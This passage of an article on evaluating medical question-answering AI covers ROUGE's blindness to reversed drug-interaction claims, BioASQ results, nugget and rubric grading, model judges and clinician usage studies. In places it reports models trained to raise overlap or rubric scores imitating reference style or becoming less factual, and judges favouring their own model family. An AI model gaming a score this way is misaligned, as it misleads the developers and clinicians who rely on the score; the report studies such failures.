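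Both versions ignore the cited sources, so citing the wrong paper does not lower the score. Very short ideal answers are also a problem. An ideal answer of just "yes" contains no word pairs, so even an excellent explanation would score zero on ROUGE-2.

### A dangerous answer that scores 0.85

Suppose a doctor asks about giving fluconazole, an antifungal drug, to a patient who takes warfarin to prevent blood clots. The ideal answer in this invented example is "fluconazole raises the bleeding risk of warfarin so check the INR within five days". The INR (international normalised ratio) is a blood test that measures how slowly blood clots, and a high result means a higher risk of bleeding. The ideal answer has 14 words and so 13 pairs of adjacent words.

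| System answer | Shared pairs | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence with "lowers" in place of "raises" | 11 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The same sentence, ending after "warfarin" | 6 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| "this antifungal increases warfarin's effect; measure clotting again in under a week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first answer scores highest but is the most dangerous, because it states that the combination makes bleeding less likely. The second is true but omits the monitoring advice. The third scores zero, although it is the only one that would keep the patient safe.

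Replacing any word in the middle of the sentence changes two word pairs, whatever the word means. If the system had written "measure the INR" instead of "check the INR", the answer would still be correct and would also score 0.85. One replaced word lowers the score less in a longer text, so a 100-word paragraph that matched the ideal answer except for one word with the opposite meaning would score 0.98.

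ROUGE-SU4 does worse here. It gives the answer with "lowers" 0.90 and the harmless answer with "measure" 0.84. The first scores higher only because "raises" comes near the start of the sentence, so it has fewer nearby words to pair with.

Omissions do lower the ROUGE score, but a vital omission can lower it no more than a trivial one. Leaving out seven words about monitoring has the same effect as leaving out seven words of background from the end of a sentence. ROUGE also penalises padding, whether or not it is harmful. A perfect copy of the ideal answer followed by 13 irrelevant words would score 0.67, well below the answer that reverses the risk.

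### ROUGE and the experts in 2024

Real answers are seldom as neat as these. BioASQ's *Task 12b* results, from the 2024 competition, show how far word-overlap scores and expert ratings disagree in practice. They list both for each system in Phase B, where the evidence is supplied. The table shows five systems from the second round, and its last column averages the experts' ratings on four scales from 1 to 5.

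| System | ROUGE-2 F1 | Readability | Recall | Precision | Repetition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-IW-3 | 0.33 | 4.61 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.71 | 4.58 |
| Mistral-7B finetune | 0.25 | 4.27 | 4.38 | 4.20 | 4.54 | 4.35 |
| IISR 2nd submit | 0.23 | 4.65 | 4.68 | 4.51 | 4.73 | 4.64 |
| dmiip2024_3 | 0.19 | 4.61 | 4.62 | 4.47 | 4.62 | 4.58 |
| LLM4SciLit | 0.06 | 3.06 | 3.25 | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.37 |

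A developer choosing between dmiip2024_3 and Mistral-7B finetune by ROUGE would have picked Mistral-7B finetune, but the experts rated dmiip2024_3 higher on all four scales. Its answers contained only 17% of the ideal answers' word pairs, yet the experts gave it 4.62 for recall, so it must have expressed most of the necessary facts in other words. UR-IW-3 had the highest ROUGE-2 F1 of the round and the same average expert score as dmiip2024_3.

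ROUGE did identify the worst systems. Of the 37 with ROUGE scores in that round, the five with an F1 below 0.10 also had the lowest average scores from the experts. But 0.10 isn't a reliable cutoff. In the fourth round of Phase A+, where systems answered without that evidence, Fleming-1 scored just under 0.10 yet averaged 4.03 with the experts.

The mismatch between ROUGE scores and expert ratings has existed since the competition began. In the first round of 2013, according to BioASQ, the highest ROUGE-2 score (0.23) went to one of the organisers' baseline programs, which copied sentences. Experts rated its answers between 2.5 and 3.2 on the four scales. They rated another system, Wishart-S1, between 3.7 and 4.3, although its ROUGE-2 score was slightly lower (0.21). Copying probably raises the ROUGE-2 score because experts write their ideal answers from snippets, so a program that copies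 the same snippets will share many of their phrases even if the result reads badly.

### What averages above 4 hide

The experts' scores also separate the better systems poorly. In the second round of Phase B in 2024, 29 of the 37 systems averaged at least 4.00 on every scale. Those 29 systems had ROUGE-2 F1 scores from 0.16 to 0.33, but their overall averages from the experts ranged only from 4.17 to 4.64.

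Gaps this narrow can result from very different failures. Each round in 2024 had 85 questions, so the 0.24-point difference in average recall between dmiip2024_3 and Mistral-7B finetune amounts to about 20 points over the round. The weaker system might have lost one point on each of 20 answers, perhaps by leaving out minor details. Or it might have scored the same on 80 answers and got 1 instead of 5 on the other five. The published average would be the same in both cases, but the second would worry a hospital much more.

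A single disastrous answer is even harder to see in the averages. If two systems differed on only one question, where one got 5 on all four scales and the other got 1, their averages would differ by only 0.05 points. Neighbouring systems in the table often differ by that much, and an expert grading slightly more generously on another day could produce the same gap.

BioASQ could make these scores more useful, with no extra grading, by publishing how many answers got 1 or 2 on each scale. A developer could then read the low-scoring answers, and a buyer could see whether a system with an average of 4.6 gives a few very bad answers or many slightly flawed ones.

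### What happened when a team tuned to the score

*BIT.UA at BioASQ 13B* (Jonker, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that ROUGE scores were a misleading guide to how experts would later rank the University of Aveiro team's runs in the 2024 competition. In the second round of Phase A+, one run ranked second by ROUGE-2 F1 but only ninth with the experts. In the fourth round, a run that ranked twentieth by F1 came third with the experts.

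These ranks make the disagreement look bigger than it was, because the experts' averages were so close together. In BioASQ's *Task 12b* results for Phase A+, only 0.23 points separated first place from ninth in the second round. In the fourth round, the Aveiro run missed first place by less than 0.01. The two joint winners of that round also had the highest ROUGE-2 F1 (0.28), but the Aveiro run scored only 0.16, so a team using ROUGE to decide which run to keep would have discarded one that experts rated practically as good.

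The run with the second-highest F1 used Gemma 2B, a small language model the team had trained further on BioASQ's old questions and ideal answers. Such training can lead a model to copy the experts' writing habits, such as their usual sentence length and stock phrases, which raises the overlap even if the training adds no medical knowledge.

The team had also tried to raise ROUGE recall. It did this most successfully in Phase B by giving the models snippets, and its runs had the highest recall in the first two rounds. The experts ranked those two runs 23rd and 20th. The first shared 46% of the ideal answers' word pairs but had an F1 of only 0.16, so most of its text had no match. The experts gave it 4.76 for recall, 3.72 for precision and 4.01 for repetition. So the answers contained the facts, but the reader had to find them among irrelevant and repeated material.

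Shortening the answers had the opposite effect. In the third and fourth rounds of Phase A+, the team used another model, Mixtral, to summarise some of the drafts. Jonker and colleagues report that this lowered ROUGE recall and brought only modest gains in F1. The experts, however, ranked the summaries much higher, and one of the summarised runs came third in the fourth round.

However, the summaries seem to have lost information as well as padding. The table compares that run with one of the team's unsummarised runs from the same round.

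| Aveiro run, fourth round of Phase A+ | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-2 F1 | Readability | Recall | Precision | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsummarised (bioinfo-0) | 0.36 | 0.15 | 4.47 | 4.55 | 3.87 | 4.48 |
| Summarised (bioinfo-3) | 0.23 | 0.16 | 4.61 | 4.28 | 4.09 | 4.65 |

The summarised run scored higher on three scales but lower on recall, the one that measures omissions. Its higher overall rank depends on treating a gain in readability as equal to a loss of necessary information. This could be a bad trade for a clinician if the missing text was a warning rather than background. Developers should therefore check the experts' recall score separately, whatever they use to choose between drafts.

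### The 2025 and 2026 results

BioASQ has now published the experts' scores for 2025, and they include a bigger reversal than the one between dmiip2024_3 and Mistral-7B finetune. In the third round of Phase B, BioASQ's *Task 13b* results give the system RMC_1 a ROUGE-2 F1 of 0.25 and UR-IW-4 only 0.14. The experts scored UR-IW-4 higher on every scale, with an average of 4.42 compared with 3.67 for RMC_1. RMC_1 did particularly badly on readability, at 2.89, which ROUGE-2 doesn't directly measure because it counts shared word pairs.

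The 2025 results also show that an answer's ROUGE score can change after the competition even if the answer doesn't. In the first round of Phase B, the Aveiro team entered one run written by a single model and four that merged several drafts. The preliminary ROUGE-2 F1 was 0.19 for the single model and between 0.13 and 0.14 for the merged runs, which surprised the team because it had thought the merged answers were better. In the final results, the single model still has 0.19, but the merged runs have risen to between 0.19 and 0.20, all slightly above the single model.

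The likely cause is that experts had revised or added to the ideal answers by then. Jonker and colleagues complain that teams draw conclusions from preliminary scores before the reference material is final. The experts gave one of the merged runs the highest average score of the five, although all five averages were between 4.23 and 4.35. Dropping the merging step because of the first scores would have been a mistake, or at best would have gained nothing.

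Jonker and colleagues got their best preliminary result that year in the fourth round of Phase A+, where a larger Gemma model they had trained on BioASQ-style answers ranked first of all systems by ROUGE-2 F1. Three of their other runs ranked 33rd, 46th and 47th. They were more cautious about the first-place result, saying they could not tell whether the model gave better answers or had just learned BioASQ's style.

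The comparison is not yet possible for 2026. Nentidis and colleagues reported in September that the experts had not finished grading, so the paragraphs had no official ranking at that point.

The ROUGE scores already released for Phase A+ are low. In the first round, 15 of the 53 systems in BioASQ's *Task 14b* results scored below 0.10 on ROUGE-2 F1, a cutoff that had identified the worst systems in one round of 2024. These scores are not enough to show that all 15 systems are bad. Fleming-2 had the highest ROUGE-2 recall of the round (0.27) but an F1 of 0.09, which suggests that its long answers were compared with short ideal ones. The ideal answers may also change again, as they probably did in 2025. Comparing ROUGE scores from different years is therefore a poor way to tell whether systems have improved.

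### Where counting shared words still helps

BioASQ warns above its results that "good ROUGE results do not always imply good manual scores." The warning appeared on the *Task 7b* page in 2019 and again on the pages for 2024, 2025 and 2026. The organisers still publish ROUGE scores, which have sensible uses.

ROUGE is best used to compare versions of the same system. It takes seconds to run on hundreds of questions and gives the same result every time. If the average score falls from 0.25 to 0.08 after a developer updates the search index, something has probably broken. The system may be returning empty answers, cutting them off halfway or searching the wrong collection. The comparison works only if the questions, the ideal answers and the instructions on length stay the same, and a steady score doesn't mean that the new version is safe.

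A developer can also compare the old version's answers directly with the new version's, which needs no ideal answers. A clinician can then start with the answers that overlap least, since those changed most. But the clinician would read the most dangerous kind of change last, because an answer that swaps "raises" for "lowers" overlaps almost completely with the old one. A second program should therefore flag every change to a number, a unit, a drug name, a "not" or a word that gives a direction, however high the overlap. Some of these changes will be corrections, so a clinician still has to decide which version is right.

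Developers shouldn't use ROUGE to choose between two systems that both work, or train a model to raise its ROUGE score. The Aveiro team's experience suggests that such training will make the model imitate the style of the ideal answers or include more of their phrases, and neither change makes it more likely to warn a doctor about warfarin.

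## Grading by facts, rubrics and model judges

Counting shared words is a poor test of meaning, so newer methods compare the facts in two answers or check an answer against a list of criteria. A language model usually does the grading, which is fast but adds a new source of error.

### Splitting answers into nuggets

A nugget is one small fact, separated from a longer answer so that a grader can check it alone. The grader, a person or a program, splits both the ideal answer and the system answer into nuggets, then looks for pairs that state the same fact. Two scores follow:

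nugget recall = nuggets in the ideal answer that the system answer matches ÷ all nuggets in the ideal answer

nugget precision = nuggets in the system answer that match the ideal answer ÷ all nuggets in the system answer

Low recall is a sign of omissions. Low precision means the system answer contains material the ideal answer lacks, and that material may be false, irrelevant or useful.

Suppose the ideal answer to the warfarin question were longer and contained five nuggets. The table compares two invented system answers. It takes its weights for mild, moderate and severe harm (1, 8 and 24) from *First, do NOHARM* and applies them to the harm that could follow if a nugget were missing.

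| Nugget in the ideal answer | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluconazole blocks the enzyme CYP2C9 | 1 | Yes | No |
| CYP2C9 breaks down warfarin | 1 | Yes | No |
| The effect lasts for days after the last dose of fluconazole | 8 | Yes | No |
| The combination raises the risk of bleeding | 24 | Yes | Yes |
| Check the INR within five days | 24 | No | Yes |
| **Recall, all nuggets equal** | | 80% | 40% |
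| **Recall, weighted** | | 59% (34 of 58) | 83% (48 of 58) |

Answer A scores twice as high as answer B without weights, but lower with them. B would serve a hurried doctor better because A explains the danger but leaves out the test that would detect it. The weights are a clinical judgement, so experts should set them before seeing any system's answer.

Weighting recall doesn't change precision, which still falls when an answer adds useful advice missing from the ideal answer. For example, if answer B also advised asking about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, its precision would fall from 100% to 67%.

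Matching is the step most likely to hide a dangerous error. Many programs match nuggets by similarity, as dense retrieval does, so a dangerously wrong sentence such as "The combination lowers the risk of bleeding" could match the fourth nugget and earn full credit.

### BioACE

Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *BioACE*, tried to automate most of what BioGen's human assessors do. Their software has four parts:

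- Nuggets: experts write the nuggets for the reference answer, and Llama 3.3 extracts them from the system answer. A program then matches the two lists by similarity.
- Completeness: a model gives each sentence one of BioGen's four labels, from "required" to "inappropriate".
- Correctness: a classifier decides whether a passage from a paper backs a sentence.
- Citations: a model decides whether each cited abstract supports, contradicts or is neutral towards its sentence.

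The team tested the software on 30 systems' answers to 40 of BioGen's 2024 questions. Experts had already labelled these answers. The team ranked the systems by the automatic grades and by the experts' labels, then compared the two rankings. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Grade | Correlation with the experts' ranking |
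|---|---|
| Nugget recall | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Share of sentences that are required | 0.86 |
| Share of sentences that are harmful | 0.27 |
| Share of sentences with a supporting citation | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Share of citations that support their sentence | 0.38 to 0.58 |
| Share of citations that contradict their sentence | 0.25 to 0.40 |

The figures for required and harmful sentences come from Llama 3.3 without extra training, which the team preferred overall. The ranges for recall and citations cover different ways of matching or comparing the text.

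The software's "completeness" score is the share of an answer's sentences that are required, which BioGen calls precision. A one-sentence answer would score 100% if that sentence were required, however much it left out. Nugget recall measures omissions better, and its ranking agrees well with the experts' labels. But the team compared it with BioGen's cluster measure, which has the faults described earlier. Both measures also tend to favour longer answers, which may explain some of the agreement.

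The absolute recall percentages mean little because they depend on the matching model. For the same answers, average recall was 58% with one model and 48% with another. The second model's ranking of the systems was closer to the experts' ranking.

The correlation for harm is low partly because most of the runs contained no harmful sentences, which left little to rank. But several of the models never used the "inappropriate" label, so a hospital could not use them to detect harm.

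The best type of correctness classifier had F1 scores of about 97% to 98%. However, the "incorrect" examples in this test paired a sentence with a passage that experts had not marked as its evidence, and spotting a wrong passage is much easier than spotting a dose that is ten times too high. The team also tried the classifiers on up to 100 retrieved papers per question, counting a sentence as correct if any short passage in any paper seemed to support it. Scores rose with the number of papers. Better evidence may explain some of that rise, but each extra paper also gives the classifier another chance to wrongly count a sentence as correct.

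The high correlation for citation coverage probably reflects how many citations each system gave, since a system that cites little will score badly with any grader. Deciding whether a citation supports its sentence was much harder. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their citation grading leaves "ample room for improvement". The grading worked best when the model compared lists of nuggets from the answer and the abstract.

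### How HealthBench scores an answer

A rubric is a list of criteria written for one question. An answer gains or loses points for each criterion it meets. Unlike an ideal answer, a rubric can list what a good answer must not contain.

The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create its 5,000 realistic conversations. The doctors wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double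 dose of warfarin after a missed one.

A model judge, GPT-4.1, checks the answer against each criterion separately. The score is the points earned, minus any deductions, divided by the maximum possible.

Good content can therefore offset dangerous content in the score. Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria worth 5, 7 and 8 points, and the warfarin criterion is worth −8. An answer that meets all three but also recommends the double dose scores 12 out of 20, or 60%. A safe answer that meets only the first two also scores 60%.

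*ClinConsensus* limits this kind of compensation. Each of its 2,500 cases has 30 criteria, and an answer gets no credit unless it reaches a threshold of ten criteria met. This denies partial credit to answers that meet only a few criteria, but a long answer can still pass even if one sentence could kill a patient. A simple remedy would be to give zero to any answer that meets a criterion for severe harm.

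Separate scores for each kind of criterion are also more useful than a total. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of all available points, 54.2% of the accuracy points and 21.6% of the completeness points. Among summaries whose rubric listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% contained it. These summaries are for the public, so the figures don't apply to clinical products. The researchers also found no relation between a summary's accuracy and how well its sources supported it, so a rubric score can't replace a check of the citations.

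HealthBench's developers compared their model judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians. The data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*). GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. On a sample of 3,000, Agnoli and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians.

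Matching the physicians is a fairly low standard, because they disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases. The test also used only 34 general criteria that many conversations share, so it gives little evidence of how well the judge handles the thousands of criteria written for single questions, which contain most of the medical detail.

*MeditronFO* (2026) used the open model Gemma-4-31B as its grader. Gemma also agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another (0.698 compared with 0.672), but it was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the question-specific criteria and stricter on the general ones. Two graders can pass the same test of agreement with physicians and still give different scores, so HealthBench scores are comparable only if the same grader produced them.

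### Tests written for clinicians

Most of the original HealthBench conversations involve patients. In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks from physicians. The tasks cover consultations about patient care, writing and documentation, and finding and combining evidence. The last category is closest to what a question-answering system does. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores at launch.

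| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the table doesn't show what current products can do. In about a third of the tasks, doctors had looked for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their normal rate. A score of 59 therefore doesn't mean that 59% of ordinary questions get a good answer. When doctors tried the product in their own work before launch, they rated 99.6% of responses in 6,924 conversations as safe and accurate.

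The most puzzling figure in the table is the physicians' score of 43.7, less than half the points available under criteria set by other doctors. The physicians may have written briefly and left out advice they considered obvious, or the criteria may reflect one author's preferences. Either way, the model's higher score of 59.0 doesn't show that it is safer than a doctor.

One objection to the test is that OpenAI wrote it, ran it and came first. The judge is also GPT-5.4, according to *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), so in the two highest scores a model graded its own answers. OpenAI replies that its models also lead in outside tests such as Stanford's MedHELM, and that anyone can download the questions. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) adds a comparison in which physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above answers that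 other physicians had written. This avoids having a model grade itself, but OpenAI still chose the conversations. Outside researchers could settle much of this by regrading answers to the public questions with a judge from another company.

In *ClinConsensus*, 1,496 of the cases address professionals. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) describes a test in which systems must combine a patient's records with what the patient reports. A model writes three to six criteria per question, and for safety-critical decisions, one criterion must check that the answer does not make a dangerous recommendation.

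Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists more recent results for questions about medical records, with separate scores for completeness and accuracy on a test called MLCR-AA. The best completeness score is 64.8%, from Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the best accuracy score is 98.9%, from GPT-6.2 Sol. Reading a record is a different task from searching the literature, but the results suggest that omissions remain a larger problem than inaccuracies for current models.

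### Errors that no criterion anticipates

A rubric can only penalise an error that its author thought of. Farrow and colleagues tested how often this matters by planting one error in each of several thousand answers and scoring the answers before and after. They used 13 types of error, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or an invented study. In an answer about a child's ear infection, for example, a model replaced acetaminophen and ibuprofen with aspirin, which can give children a rare but dangerous condition called Reye's syndrome.

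Altering an answer most often left its score unchanged on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, which draws on real cases posted online. The team also calculated how often the rubric scored the original answer above the altered one, counting ties as half, so chance would give 0.5. The result was 0.599 for HealthBench and little better than chance for HealthBench Professional, probably because HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per question.

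Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, assessed 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of the reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They were unanimous about wrong doses and wrong thresholds (such as the blood pressure at which to act), yet these were among the errors that rubrics detected worst. A rubric's author can foresee that an answer might tell someone with chest pain to wait, and can write a criterion against it, but can't list every possible wrong number.

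A better judge would not solve this. When Farrow and colleagues regraded some of the HealthBench answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, ties were still the most common result. Adding general criteria for the 13 types helped with some of them and let the judge catch 90.6% of the invented studies, but it also led the judge to label genuine studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

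Checking answers against outside sources did better at catching the errors that the rubrics had missed. The team split the answers in 380 pairs into claims and searched for evidence on each claim. This caught about 78% of the planted errors and worked particularly well for wrong doses. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, but some of those flags may have been right, because nobody had verified the originals.

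The study shows that an answer can recommend a lethal dose and still get a high rubric score. It doesn't show how many errors in real answers go unpenalised, because the planted errors may differ from those that models make naturally. Developers who train models to raise their rubric scores should be especially careful, since Farrow and colleagues cite work in which such training made answers more complete but less factual.

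### Opinion as the standard

Rubrics also reflect the opinions of the people who write them. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no reasons for how its criteria were chosen and weighted, and doesn't link them to evidence. It proposes generating rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines instead, which makes each criterion traceable. However, clinicians ask many questions that no guideline covers, and physicians can write criteria for those.

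Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that guidelines are also a poor standard, because they are coarse and can hide uncertainty. If experts' opinions define the right answer, a test can't show that an answer is better than any expert's. They want researchers to use data on what happened to real patients after treatment. Such data could show which of two drugs works better, but a clinician would still have to judge whether a short answer about warfarin should mention black stools.

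Borgohain and Mariathas found that giving graders better instructions would probably do little to reduce disagreement. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the grades, and differences between criteria another 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. Test writers could therefore reduce some of the disagreement by supplying the missing details, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

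### Model judges on BioASQ answers

A model judge can also grade without nuggets or a rubric, by giving marks on the same scales as BioASQ's experts. Hijazi, Mollá and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Biomedical Query-Focused Summarisation*, tested this on answers their team's systems submitted in 2021 and 2022. They gave the judge the question, the ideal answer and the system answer. The table shows how closely the judge's grades followed the experts', answer by answer.

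| Method | Precision and recall combined | Recall alone |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 with plain instructions | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4, shown other automatic scores | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5, trained on experts' grades from 2020 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

With plain instructions, the model judge graded answers barely better than counting word pairs did. Training it on earlier grades helped, but much less for recall, the scale that reflects omissions. In a separate test, GPT-4 compared answers from two systems and agreed with the experts' ranking 61% of the time.

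The systems were all of middling or high quality, so correlations were lower than they would have been if some answers were terrible, and the study didn't test whether the judges recognise a terrible answer. Hijazi and colleagues warn that their method may not be reliable enough where high-quality evaluation is essential.

*YESciEval* (2025) did include bad answers, made by deliberately corrupting the originals. In one of its tests on BioASQ questions, seven models graded answers written by Qwen2.5-72B. Six scored the original answers between 4.8 and 5.0 for correctness, but five of the seven gave the most heavily corrupted versions averages between 3.4 and 4.4. Only one judge performed as a developer would hope, giving 4.9 to the originals and 1.0 to the corrupted versions.

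### Stronger judges and better averages

Stronger models make better judges. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas. The experts' scores had a correlation of 0.59 with GPT-6 Astra's, 0.57 with one another's and 0.43 with those of the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. The exception was soundness, the quality closest to correctness, on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is indirect because the study used research ideas, not medical answers.

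Some medical studies report much higher figures. *Continually Self-Improving Language Models for Bariatric Surgery Question--Answering* (2025) gives a correlation of 0.94 between experts' and a model judge's scores for whole systems, while Hijazi and colleagues compared grades for single answers. If a judge's mistakes are random, most of them cancel out over 100 answers, so the average can be accurate even when many of the individual grades are wrong. A correlation like 0.94 is therefore useful for comparing systems, but it doesn't show whether a doctor can trust the judge's grade for one answer.

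A judge's agreement with humans also depends on who the human raters are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers, and using a model 64 times larger did not eliminate the gap. The summaries were not medical, but agreement could also differ between a researcher who wants the mechanism of a drug interaction and a family doctor who wants the dose. A developer who reports a judge's agreement should therefore say which kind of clinician provided the ratings.

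### How judges go wrong

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that model judges' agreement with experts was often moderate to strong but varied considerably between tasks. Among the common biases it lists, judges can prefer longer answers, the first of two answers, fluent writing with weak reasoning, and answers from models related to the judge.

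Length can inflate a score even when the judge makes no mistakes. About 70% of the HealthBench criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used award points, so each extra paragraph may earn points and loses them only if it meets a negative criterion. Developers can limit the problem by setting a word limit for all systems or by reporting length beside the score.

To reduce the other biases, Li and colleagues suggest randomising the order of the answers, hiding which model wrote them, and combining several judges. Hiding the name may not be enough, because a model could still favour a style like its own. *Play Favorites* (2025) measures this bias statistically by comparing judges' scores with human ones. The human scores are needed because a judge that gives its own model family high marks may be biased or may be grading better answers.

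Combining judges also won't help if they all make the same mistake. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may repeat the same outdated claim about a drug. The risk is greater when the judge uses the same evidence as the system. For example, the judge that Ribeiro and colleagues used to choose between draft answers can detect a claim that the retrieved text doesn't support, but not that the search missed a crucial trial. The team found the judge most effective for exact answers, which are easier to verify than paragraphs.

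A model that judges safety should come from a different model family than the system it grades and should run its own search. Developers should test it on answers with planted errors, especially wrong doses and reversed directions of effect, before relying on its scores.

### Uses that the measured agreement supports

Gupta and colleagues distinguish between developing a system and using it in practice. A developer only needs to know which version is better, while a clinician needs confidence in each answer. The evidence supports these grading methods much better for development than for clinical use. Nugget recall and model judges' average scores can show whether a new version leaves out more than the old one if the questions, the judge and the word limit stay the same and the difference is large. Detecting small differences between good systems still requires human graders.

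Absolute scores deserve much less trust because they depend heavily on the grader. Examples are Llama-3.3's far more lenient grading of citations in BioGen's 2025 results and the ten-point difference between BioACE's matching models. A hospital learns almost nothing from a company's claim of "95% accurate according to our AI judge" unless physicians have graded a sample of the same answers.

A judge can also help decide which answers a physician should read first, but the workload may be heavy. Suppose that ten of 1,000 answers contain an error like those that Farrow and colleagues planted. At the rates they measured, a search-based checker would catch about eight and also flag about 550 others. The physician would have to read more than half the answers and would still miss two dangerous ones, unless the review also included a random sample of those the checker had passed.

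## What happens when clinicians use the answers

A wrong answer harms a patient only if someone acts on it, and a doctor who knows the subject may quickly spot the mistake. Grading answers doesn't measure how often clinicians catch mistakes or act on them, so researchers have also studied the clinicians who read the answers.

### Who asks, and about what

The largest study of use, published in *JAMA* in October 2026 by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, examined OpenEvidence. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the paper, *When the answer will be there* (2026), 952,008 US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent the product about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users, who include nurse practitioners and pharmacists as well as doctors, rose from 355 to 703,265. Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), an Austrian report on the paper, adds that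 the average active user went from 18 questions a month to nearly 40, which implies roughly 28 million questions in June 2026.

The researchers used a language model to sort 38.8 million of the questions. About 52% concerned clinical decisions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Physicians asked most often about treatment and management (33.1%), then drugs (14.1%) and diagnosis (13.9%). However, most published evaluations of these systems cover diagnosis or exam questions, as the Swiss doctor Jean Gabriel Jeannot points out in *OpenEvidence*, an article on the *JAMA* paper. Much less is known about how well the systems answer questions on treatments and doses, where the Wisconsin pharmacists found their dangerous error.

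Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of physicians' questions fell outside their own field. Among surgeons, 70% of questions were about nonsurgical topics, according to Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026). This is worrying because doctors are least likely to notice a missing warning in a field they don't know. However, the 88% figure is for emergency medicine, where doctors routinely treat heart attacks, poisonings and broken bones. A question about a heart attack could count as cardiology without being unfamiliar to the doctor asking it, so the share of questions on unfamiliar topics is probably well below 88%.

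The study measured neither the accuracy of the answers nor what happened to patients. An accompanying editorial, quoted by Common Sense Family Doctor, adds that the researchers couldn't tell questions asked during a consultation from those asked while preparing for one or studying. Three of the authors work for OpenEvidence, and Jeannot notes that the JAMA Network licenses content to the company. These ties would matter more if the study had judged the quality of the answers instead of counting questions. About 90% of users came back from one month to the next, so they evidently find the product useful, but a doctor can also be satisfied with a wrong answer if nothing reveals the mistake.

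### Two comparisons with opposite winners

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone found that general AI models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) outperformed two products made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the study and the dispute that followed.

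The researchers began with 500 questions from two existing tests, HealthBench and MedQA, which consists of medical exam questions. A panel of three AI models assessed the answers. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini led on MedQA with 97.4%, while OpenEvidence scored 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The gap was wider on HealthBench, where GPT-5.2 scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3%, Claude 77.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

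The journal's peer reviewers objected that the general models may have learned the answers to these public tests in training, so the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. For each question, three of twelve physicians ranked the answers without knowing which system had written them. They considered correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, and the general models again ranked higher.

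This last part is the most convincing, and two outside experts Spichak interviewed, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, thought so too. Ghassemi also warned that overall rankings favour general models because they write more fluently. The sample is also small. If a system gives a dangerous answer to one question in 200, there is about a 61% chance that a test of 100 questions will produce none.

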